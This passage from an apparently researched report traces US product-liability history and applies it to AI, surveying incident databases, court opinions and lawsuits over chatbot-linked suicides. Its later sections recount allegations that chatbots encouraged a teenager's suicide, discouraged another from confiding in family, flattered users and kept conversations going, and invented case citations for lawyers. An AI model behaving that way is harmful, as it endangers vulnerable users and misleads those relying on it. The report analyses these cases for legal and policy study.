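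The FDA's review of a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker or heart valve, is demanding. The maker submits every study it knows of, a full description of the design and manufacturing process, samples, and the proposed label. FDA staff spend an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weigh the likely benefit against the likely injury. After approval, the company may not change anything that affects safety without permission. Most devices reach the market without this review because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already sold. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices that way and gave full approval to 32.

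Trials before approval involve too few patients to reveal rare injuries, so the law also requires adverse-event reporting. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. Drug makers have a similar duty. Both must report even without proof that the product caused the harm. Officials who read many reports together can notice a pattern that a single doctor would miss.

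Reports of harm don't help unless someone acts on them. The evidence in *Wyeth v. Levine* included at least 20 reports of patients who had lost a limb after an injection of the nausea drug Phenergan. Wyeth, the manufacturer, received the first in 1967 and worked with the FDA to change the label. The amputations continued, but over the following decades Wyeth never added a specific warning about the riskiest way of giving the injection.

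### How federal approval affects lawsuits

Once an agency has approved a product, its maker will argue that a jury should not be allowed to find it defective. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument for some products and rejected it for others, mostly because Congress worded the statutes differently.

Charles Riegel's catheter burst in his coronary artery in 1996, after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The FDA had fully approved the catheter. The 1976 device law forbids states to impose any safety "requirement" that differs from or adds to the federal ones, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in his case that a jury's finding of negligence or strict liability counts as a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists claims over design, testing, labelling and marketing among those the 8 to 1 ruling bars. The ruling doesn't protect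 manufacturers of devices that reached the market as substantially equivalent to older ones, so on 2005 figures it would cover about one new device in a hundred.

Congress never passed a clause expressly barring state injury suits over prescription drugs. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a physician assistant injected Phenergan for a migraine and the drug got into an artery. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label did not warn clearly enough against that method of injection. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that the FDA's approval of the label protected it from her claim. The Supreme Court ruled for Levine in 2009 because an FDA regulation let a drug maker strengthen a warning before getting the agency's approval, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused.

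The opinion also gives a reason Congress might have wanted such suits to continue. The FDA had about 11,000 drugs to monitor, and the manufacturers knew more about them than it did. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards". An early draft of the 1938 Act would have let injured patients sue under federal law, but witnesses told Congress that state tort law already gave patients that right.

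Karen Bartlett's case turned out the other way because her medicine was a generic. She developed toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that destroys the skin, after taking a generic painkiller, and the FDA recommended a specific warning about it only after she fell ill, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett*. Federal law requires generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label word for word. In 2013 the Court held, by five votes to four, that she could not sue over the drug's design either, because the manufacturer could have made it safer only by changing the label. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether she took the brand-name or generic version of the same drug. If the arthritis tablets in Ruth's case were generic, she could not sue their maker over an unclear dosage label, whatever happened to her claim against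 the chatbot.

The newest ruling extends the protection to pesticides. John Durnell won more than $1 million in Missouri after blaming the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the award, because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved a label without a cancer warning and the pesticide statute forbids states to require different labeling. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reported that the 7 to 2 decision effectively ended thousands of similar claims. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that an approved label could still lack a necessary warning, as the agency had once found in a case involving a Roundup leak. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to non-prescription drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

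Congress may still respond. Representative Anna Paulina Luna promised a bill to strip pesticide companies of the protection, and the House had already removed a national labelling rule from its farm bill. For anyone drafting an approval system for AI, the four cases show why it matters whether the statute forbids states to add any "requirement" of their own. Approval could end lawsuits such as Ruth's if it does, but they would probably continue if the statute doesn't address the point.

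### Cars, from the dealer's customer to federal standards

For most of the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only whoever had sold it to them. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court dropped that limit for any product that is dangerous if carelessly made. Donald MacPherson's car had collapsed when the wooden spokes of a wheel broke. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care and should have inspected the wheel. Buick's position resembles that of a health app company whose chatbot runs on someone else's model.

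MacPherson still had to show carelessness. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court dropped that requirement as well. William Greenman was using a combination power tool, a gift from his wife, as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck his forehead. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that nobody will inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. He had proposed the same rule in a 1944 case about an exploding soft drink bottle, but did not win a majority for it until *Greenman*. Most other states followed within about a decade.

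Both cases support Dickinson's view that judges can adapt general law to new products without a statute. They also show how long that takes, and neither made cars in general much safer. Americans had been dying in motor accidents since at least 1899, when a taxi hit Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar in New York. By 1965 around 47,000 were dying each year. Manufacturers and officials mostly blamed drivers.

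In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that the design of cars was killing people who might have survived the same crash in a safer car. It opened with the Chevrolet Corvair, over which more than 100 people were already suing General Motors. The book might have lost public attention if the company had not hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. General Motors' president had to apologise for this before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. That September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which created federal safety standards and included a clause preserving people's right to sue.

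The clause did not save every suit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted airbags, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers phase in a mix of devices. A government study concluded in 1972 that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time. The 47,000 deaths were real, but if the study is right, the law that did much to make cars safer passed partly because of a weak example and a spying scandal, which is roughly what Kuran and Sunstein would expect.

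### Tobacco and the value of documents

Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers began suing in 1954 and lost for the next forty years. Cigarette companies argued at first that nobody could have known of the danger, and later that it was common knowledge. Congress strengthened the second argument in 1965 by requiring a warning on every packet. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court threw out the award, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that a 1969 federal law barred claims that cigarette advertising should have carried stronger warnings. Cipollone's family then dropped the case. By 1994 smokers had brought roughly 800 claims, and the industry had not paid damages on any of them.

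That year, a paralegal who had been sorting files for the defence of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson leaked thousands of copied pages. In a document from 1963, the company's chief lawyer described nicotine as addictive, which the heads of the tobacco companies had just denied under oath in Congress. Mississippi's attorney general also sued the companies that year for the money the state had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies could tell a jury that a smoker had chosen to smoke, but they could hardly use that argument against a state seeking to recover its taxpayers' money.

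More than forty states followed with their own lawsuits against tobacco companies, and Minnesota's lawyers forced the companies to hand over some 30 million pages of documents. In 1997 the parties agreed on a national settlement that needed an act of Congress, but the bill failed in the Senate the next year. In November 1998 the largest companies settled directly with 46 states, promising about $206 billion over 25 years and limits on marketing, especially to young people. Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009.

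Tobacco is the strongest case for Wagner and Lytton's argument that litigation brings out what companies know, but the first damaging papers were leaked from an office that had them because of litigation, not released by court order. Private plaintiffs had lost for four decades without uncovering enough to matter, and the plaintiffs who finally got the files were governments that could afford to keep litigating.

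### Asbestos, where the suits came and the statute did not

A British doctor described a textile worker's death from asbestos dust in 1924, and Britain regulated the dust in factories from 1931. American insulation workers went on breathing it for decades. Clarence Borel, who had worked with asbestos for 33 years, sued its manufacturers in 1969. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1973, which opened the way for other lawsuits. Soon afterwards, lawyers found letters from the 1930s in which industry executives agreed that it was best to say as little as possible about asbestos.

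Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 suits against it, and dozens of other companies did the same. The research institute RAND estimated that 730,000 people had brought claims by 2002, at a cost of $70 billion, about 42% of which reached the claimants. The Supreme Court rejected attempts to settle the claims in a single class action in 1997 and 1999, and several justices came close to asking Congress for a compensation law. A bill to set up a $140 billion fund fell just short of the votes it needed in the Senate in 2006. Labour unions, insurers and manufacturers could not agree on who should pay, or whether the money would last.

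Congress has not created a national compensation program for asbestos victims, despite mass injury, thousands of verdicts, incriminating letters and the Supreme Court's plea for legislation. Federal officials did limit asbestos in workplaces from the early 1970s, but compensation still comes through the courts and trusts set up when companies went bankrupt.

### Laws that protected the defendant

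Legislatures also respond to lawsuits by restricting them, sometimes before any are filed. In 1957, before any commercial nuclear accident in the United States, power companies refused to build reactors because insurers would cover only $60 million and a government study put the damage from the worst accident at up to $7 billion. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability at $560 million, with the government paying all but the insured part. Lawmakers later moved the cost to the industry. Each operator now buys private cover, and after a large accident all of them must contribute to a shared pool, for a total of about $16 billion. In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious release, so victims need not prove carelessness. Tran's proposal for a shared AI fund draws on arrangements like this, and Weil, like Congress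 in 1957, worries about harms too large for any insurer to cover.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 after a wave of lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine. Some parents believed it had given their children brain damage, and a 1982 television documentary spread the fear. Lawsuits rose from a handful a year to more than 200 in 1985. Manufacturers withdrew, and by the end of 1984 only one was still supplying the vaccine nationally. The Act set up a compensation fund paid for by a tax on each dose. A family must file a claim with the fund before it can sue. It doesn't have to show fault, and it doesn't have to prove causation if the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all design defect suits against vaccine makers.

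Genetic research later traced many of the supposed vaccine injuries to a form of epilepsy that the children would have developed anyway. The lawsuits had threatened the supply of a useful vaccine over a harm it probably did not cause. The episode is a strong example of Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument that unpredictable verdicts drive companies out of useful activities.

Gun makers won protection from most lawsuits even though there was no shortage of guns. From 1998, more than 30 cities and counties sued them, copying the states' tobacco strategy and seeking the costs of treating and policing gun violence. Most judges dismissed the suits, but defending them was expensive, and in 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed to change how it designed and sold its guns. The industry and its supporters lobbied legislatures, and more than 30 states passed immunity laws. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection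 of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. It still allows some suits, including those where a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of victims of the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting used that exception to win a $73 million settlement in 2022 from the insurers of Remington, which made the rifle used in the attack.

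In all three cases, a small, organised group of companies could say exactly what it would lose. Injured people are seldom as organised. Three examples are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a company facing many AI lawsuits might get a statute in its favour sooner than its victims get one in theirs.

### The lags compared

The time between the first documented harm and the main federal statute ranges from a few months to more than half a century.

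| Product | First documented harm | First lawsuits | Turning point | Law | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Autumn 1937 | Within a year | More than 100 deaths in two months | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 8 months |
| Thalidomide (US response) | November 1961, in Germany | 1960s | Kefauver goes to the press, July 1962 | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 11 months |
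| Dalkon Shield | Early 1970s | Early 1970s | Thousands of claims | Medical Device Amendments, 1976 | At most 6 years |
| Cars | 1899 | MacPherson, decided 1916 | Nader's book and the GM apology, 1965–66 | Vehicle safety act, 1966 | 67 years |
| Tobacco | 1950 | 1954 | Leaked files and first state suit, 1994 | Warning labels, 1965; state settlement, 1998; FDA authority, 2009 | 15, 48 and 59 years |
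| Asbestos | 1924, in Britain | 1960s | Borel decision, 1973 | Workplace limits, early 1970s; no compensation law | Nearly 50 years; compensation still open |
| Nuclear power | None at a commercial plant | None | Insurers' limits | Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Law came first |
| Whooping cough vaccine | 1974 (disputed study) | Few before 1980 | Shortage, 1984–85 | Compensation fund, 1986 | 12 years |
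| Guns | No usable starting date | First city suits, 1998 | Smith & Wesson agreement, 2000 | Liability shield, 2005 | 7 years from the city suits |

The two shortest lags after an injury occurred when the harm appeared quickly, in a form doctors could recognise, while a bill was already before Congress. The long lags involved diseases that take decades to develop and deaths that looked like the victims' own fault. An average of the last column would mean very little, because these cases are famous for having ended in a law or a giant settlement. Historians tend to start from a statute and look back for the tragedy that led to it, so they often leave out dangerous products to which Congress never responded.

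Harmful products that led to no law of their own were common even in 1937. When FDA Commissioner Walter Campbell called for a new law after the elixir deaths, he listed other drugs that were still harming patients. Dinitrophenol had killed some people and blinded others, cinchophen had destroyed livers, and careless use of thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned more. Of the five drugs, only the elixir led to its own law. The real proportion may be much lower than one in five, since Campbell mentioned only the drugs he remembered.

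The same hindsight affects the choice of starting dates. People date the tobacco evidence from 1950 because later research confirmed two studies from that year. At the time, they were two findings among many, and much of the medical profession doubted them. A well-founded alarm about AI in 2026 may look no different from the alarm over the whooping cough vaccine.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest similarity among these cases is that the companies privately held evidence of harm. Wyeth had the amputation reports, asbestos makers had the letters, and cigarette companies had decades of their own research. AI developers have test results and, usually, the conversations themselves. They may hold even more of the evidence than a drug maker does, because doctors can test a patient's blood for a drug but have no similar test for what a chatbot said.

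AI can also cause harm slowly or in ways that are hard to detect. When Lenz first sent a general questionnaire to the parents of malformed babies, about 20% of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked about the drug by name, half did. A coroner who never asks about chatbots will likewise undercount the deaths in which they played a part. The malformations Lenz studied were rare enough to stand out, but depression, suicide and medication errors are common even without AI. Identifying AI's role in them is therefore more like linking smoking to lung cancer than like tracing deaths to a poisoned elixir.

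A medicine, on the other hand, stays the same. Phenergan was the same drug in 2000, when Diana Levine lost her arm, as in 1967, so each earlier amputation was evidence about the product that injured her. A developer may replace a chatbot's model several times before a lawsuit over it reaches trial, and can argue that complaints about one version are weak evidence about the next. Frequent updates would also make premarket approval difficult. The Court protected Medtronic because the FDA had approved one exact design and forbidden significant changes. A regulator of AI would have to review every update or approve something less specific than a design, such as the company's testing process.

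Chatbot use also has no standard dose. Studies of smoking persuaded people partly because heavier smokers died more often, and a packet a day means much the same thing for everyone. Hours spent with a chatbot aren't comparable in this way, because one user may get recipes while another gets encouragement to mix drugs.

AI companies can often withdraw a dangerous product faster than the FDA's inspectors could in 1937. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it in minutes and may be able to search its logs for everyone who received the dangerous answer. But if people have downloaded the model to their own machines, no one can recall it, and the copies are harder to find than the bottles those inspectors were looking for.

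## Counting AI incidents and counting court cases

Famous cases such as the elixir and the Corvair cannot show how often AI harm gets a legal response. To measure that, researchers need a list that also includes harms nobody sued over. Two public lists of AI incidents come closest to such a list, and a group at the University of Washington has compared one of them with the written rulings of US federal courts.

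### What gets onto an incident list

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged incidents as well as proven ones. Most entries start when a volunteer submits a news story, and an editor then decides whether it describes a distinct incident. Its incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The OECD's automated monitor, which dated Sam Nelson's case from his parents' lawsuit, uses language models to pick out stories about AI harm from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. It also lists "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. On 5 December 2026 it showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards.

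Neither total is a count of harms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six conditions that must be met before a harm appears in an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Ruth's overdose could easily be left out because nobody recognised that AI played a part.

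The same researchers tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor had 77 for 2025, but only three individual cases were left after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories. They used OpenAI's published figures on its own users to estimate the true number at about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because they assumed other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and it counts bad answers, not injuries. Even if it were a hundred times too high, the databases would have missed nearly all of these conversations.

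Databases also miss some kinds of harm more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion seldom produce an event that a journalist can report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says that news-based lists over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. An editor's interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press, which added a cluster of Kosovan entries to the database. That cluster does not show how common such videos are in Kosovo.

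Trends in incident counts are as hard to interpret as totals. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that reports to the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. More press interest in AI would raise the count even if nothing had become more dangerous, but the press also stops covering familiar failures, which lowers the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that the second effect is much larger. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

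### Twenty years of federal opinions

For *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) searched the federal government's publishing site for court opinions, in which judges explain their rulings, that had the words "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. The search, in April 2026, found 727 opinions, the earliest from 2006. One author read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, which left 559.

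The team developed its categories by reading randomly chosen opinions in five rounds of ten, and the language model GPT-5 sorted the rest. Two people then checked 50 of the model's classifications. Agreement on the topic of the dispute was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In the paper's main table, intellectual property makes up 28.8% of the opinions, AI used in legal proceedings 27.1%, consumer protection 18.3% and harmful conduct 8.1%. These percentages are based on 469 opinions, although the full total is 559. The difference of 90 is entirely in AI used in legal proceedings, where the text gives 217 opinions but the table's percentage corresponds to only 127. Out of all 559, AI in legal proceedings is the largest category at 38.8%, while intellectual property falls to 24.2% and harmful conduct to 6.8%.

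A claim like Ruth's would count as harmful conduct, a category with 38 opinions in twenty years. Not all concern an injured person; in one, a company accused another of using its AI service without paying. In a case closer to Ruth's, passengers said that Uber's software had flagged a ride as a high risk for sexual assault and that the company had neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger.

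The yearly number of court opinions involving AI has more than doubled since 2023. Some of that growth has little to do with AI products hurting people. Few litigants could have drafted a filing with AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so most of the 217 opinions on AI in legal proceedings are probably recent. Outside that category, generative AI was the technology at issue in 44 opinions, 25 of them from 2025.

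The search has gaps that matter for injury cases. It misses opinions that refer only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It also misses everything from state courts. A Californian with an ordinary injury claim against a Californian developer usually has to sue in state court, and several of the largest developers are based in California.

Counting opinions is also an unreliable way to count lawsuits. A case that settles before the judge rules on anything leaves no opinion, while a long patent fight may leave several. Yu and colleagues chose the government site partly because the alternatives were less accessible or too expensive. The 38 opinions are therefore best read as a minimum for federal injury disputes over AI, and they are a poor guide to how many people sued.

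### Where the two records disagree

Yu and colleagues compared their set of court opinions with the AI Incident Database as it stood in March 2026. One coder matched the legal categories to a standard list of AI risks by comparing their descriptions.

| Subject of federal opinions | Share of opinions | Nearest type of recorded incident | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 28.8% | Devaluation of human effort | 0.2% |
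| Data protection | 9.2% | Privacy and security | 7.7% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 4.7% | Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.9% |
| Split between consumer protection, harmful conduct and data protection | No single figure | Fraud, scams and manipulation | 19.5% |
| No clear counterpart | – | Safety failures and limitations of AI systems | 26.4% |
| No clear counterpart | – | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 8.5% |

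The gap in the last two rows is smaller than it looks. The incident categories describe what went wrong with the technology, while the legal categories describe the kind of claim. A rail company's faulty track-monitoring system could count as a safety failure in one list and harmful conduct in the other. Tort law also explains some of the gap, since the database accepts near misses but a plaintiff normally needs an injury.

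The gap between incidents and court cases is harder to dismiss for discrimination, because both lists have a category for it. Yu and colleagues suggest that plaintiffs often have to prove intent to discriminate, which is difficult when an opaque system made the decision. This explains the gap better for constitutional claims than for employment claims, because the main federal employment law has let workers challenge a practice for its effects alone since 1971. Many rejected applicants may never learn that software scored them, which is one of the situations in which Shavell expected lawsuits to fail.

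His prediction that small, scattered harms seldom reach court is less accurate elsewhere. Class actions, in which many people sue together, produced 37 of the opinions. They rely mostly on consumer-protection and privacy laws, including the Illinois law on face scans and the federal law on automated calls. Both laws set a sum for each violation, so plaintiffs don't have to prove how much an unwanted scan harmed them, and a lawyer can afford to bring thousands of tiny claims at once.

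Some cases reach a judge but end without a ruling on the harm. Defendants point to terms of service that send disputes to private arbitration, or argue that the court has no power over a company based elsewhere. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims' families blamed the site's recommendations for spreading terrorist content. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it did not decide whether the recommendations had contributed to the attacks.

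Yu and colleagues compared totals and did not trace individual incidents, so their comparison doesn't show what proportion of recorded incidents end up in court. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) come closer in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* They used a language model to label the responses reported in one news article for each incident in three databases. Among entries with any reported response, 253 of 1,127 from the AI Incident Database (22%) and 1,113 of 4,548 from the OECD's monitor (24%) involved a court or the police. Including entries with no reported response lowers the OECD's share to 16%.

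Those figures overestimate how often injured people sue, because they include arrests and prosecutions, and because newspapers are more likely to report a lawsuit than a problem fixed quietly. They could also be too low, because the article used for each incident was usually the first one linked to it and would miss a lawsuit filed a year later.

### Invented citations

Courts have responded within months to one kind of AI failure, in which lawyers and people representing themselves file documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. Austin (2025), on the blog eDiscovery Today, dates the first two rulings to June 2023. *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association* came first, and *Mata v. Avianca* followed eight days later. In *Mata*, two New York lawyers had relied on ChatGPT in an injury claim against an airline. They filed the made-up cases on 1 March, and on 22 June the judge fined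 them and their firm $5,000.

Later penalties have varied. A Utah lawyer had to pay the other side's fees, refund his client and give $1,000 to a legal charity, and a California court ordered two law firms to pay $31,000. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse".

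Some judges made rules about AI before anyone in their own courtroom had misused it. At the end of May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order for every case before him. It required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its work. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar requirement that November and dropped it in 2024. Other judges have used discovery orders to stop lawyers from putting confidential documents into AI tools that train on what users enter.

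Formal rules have taken longer. Florida changed its court rules in 2026, three years after *Mata*, to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft evidence rule, Rule 707, for public comment. It would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Federal rules normally need Supreme Court approval and then a period of review by Congress, so a draft takes years to come into force.

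The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions about AI-invented material in court. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Charlotin's database covers only one type of error but is longer than the AI Incident Database, which covers every type. Fake citations are unlikely to be the most common harm from AI, but courts issue a written ruling nearly every time they catch one.

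Judges moved quickly against invented citations partly because the offence is unusually easy to punish. The opposing lawyer has good reason to look up the citations, and it is easy to check whether a case exists. The person responsible has signed the document and is already before the court. Judges could rely on powers they had long held over lawyers' conduct, without waiting for a plaintiff or deciding whether a chatbot is a product. They may also have moved quickly because they were among the victims. Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained in January 2026 that invented cases waste the court's time as well as the opponent's, and may damage the reputation of judges named as authors of fake opinions.

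Ruth's case has none of those advantages, so a judge who cared just as much about her injury would still need years to reach a verdict. Self-interest may have added some urgency, but ease of proof would explain most of the speed on its own. The slow progress of Rule 707 supports this explanation. AI evidence also threatens the courts directly, but its reliability is much harder to judge than whether a cited case exists.

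The sanctions also fell on the people who used the chatbots, not on the companies that made them. Popchanovska and colleagues found no report of a developer restricting its product in the fake-citation cases they traced. Fines have not stopped the problem from growing, although Charlotin's rising total reflects wider use of AI and better searching as well as lawyers' behaviour.

### Why rising counts do not show that harm causes lawsuits

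Counts of AI incidents and AI court opinions have both risen since 2023, but wider use of AI would raise both even if no particular incident had led to a lawsuit. Rising counts could also hide a falling rate of harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in the United States tripled between 2024 and 2025, while harmful responses rose to about 1.7 times their earlier number. The chance of a harmful response per conversation therefore fell by nearly half, even as the number of potential plaintiffs grew.

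Lawsuits can also add incidents to the lists. Atherton's roundup includes sanctions against lawyers and plaintiffs' allegations as incidents in their own right. A death like Sam Nelson's may be listed only when the family sues, which raises both counts at once.

To measure how often harm leads to litigation, a researcher would have to search several years of state and federal court records for each incident from a given year. Comparing similar incidents that did and did not draw a response would help show why. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) tried a version of this in *From Incidents to Insights*, using 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, although only 48 had a public response from the developer, the deployer or someone else involved. They expected companies to be held more accountable when the developer and deployer were publicly known, but found no such pattern. The strongest calls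 for legislation followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, where a victim may have nobody to sue.

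## Lawsuits over chatbots

Most lawsuits that blame a chatbot for an injury are in California's state courts, which the University of Washington count left out. As of early December 2026, no American jury appears to have decided one. So far the lawsuits have produced many allegations, a few early rulings and some private settlements.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. According to her complaint, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. His favourite chatbots imitated figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He felt that he had fallen in love with one character, gave up basketball and did worse at school. His therapist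 didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could come home to it right now. It urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

Garcia also sued Google. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot model there, but Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety policies. They left and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the startup with computing power, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal and rehired both men.

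In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. She was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, so she had to treat Garcia's account as true.

| Issue | What Conway decided | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The app is a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks | Whether the design was defective |
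| Speech | She was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output is speech | Whether it is speech |
| Google | The alleged facts could make Google liable as the maker of a component, or for knowingly helping | Whether the alleged facts are true |
| Duty of care | A company that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions | Whether the company was careless, and whether that caused the death |
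| Emotional distress | She dismissed the claim because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not aimed at the mother | Nothing |
| The founders | She refused for now to release them on the ground that a Florida court had no power over them | They could raise the point again after 90 days |

Conway's ruling was narrower than many summaries claimed. Mealey's (2025), a legal news service, reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law, that its outputs are not protected speech and that Google's involvement makes it liable. Conway decided none of these points so broadly, and ruled only that Google could not leave the case early.

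No higher court reviewed the order. A company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as the free-speech group FIRE explains on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas who had made similar claims, but did not disclose the terms. The settlement does not establish that the app caused Sewell's death, and the order is one trial judge's view, which other judges are free to reject.

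The order still mattered to lawyers deciding whether to file. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor sceptical of this kind of lawsuit, predicted that the order would bring more cases. He added that early wins might give the plaintiffs false hope.

### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it at length about suicide. In their account, the chatbot discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt and offered to help him write a note. They say OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. They later added a claim that the company had deliberately loosened its rules for how the model handles conversations about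 suicide.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The company also said he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing its safeguards. Much of the dispute is over the same chat logs, in which OpenAI emphasises the chatbot's warnings and the Raines emphasise what it wrote after them.

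Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed on a single day that month. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of them, in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT's upgrade to the model GPT-4o. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), from the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counts five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among these seven cases and *Raine*. In the other three, the users survived and blame the chatbot for psychological harm. The blog took its figures from the plaintiffs' petition and warned that such documents are partisan.

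The lawyers seeking to have the eight cases handled together argued that all of them concerned the same version of ChatGPT. They object to its design: a memory that stored intimate details, mannerisms that imitated empathy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user felt, and replies that kept conversations going. They also allege that OpenAI tested it too little and did not warn users. Four of the complaints rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness, and the petition cites California's law against assisting a suicide.

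On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate twelve lawsuits in one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the plan. Adam Raine's father opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of a woman whose son killed her. Murphy found the cases complex enough to manage together but did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective. He paused all twelve until a coordination judge took over, which meant OpenAI could not challenge the complaints and the plaintiffs could not file discovery motions. The Raines had the most to lose from the delay because they had sued months before anyone else in the group.

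*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group behind many of the cases, had filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the coordinated claims are legally valid or to have announced a trial date.

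### When the user harms someone else

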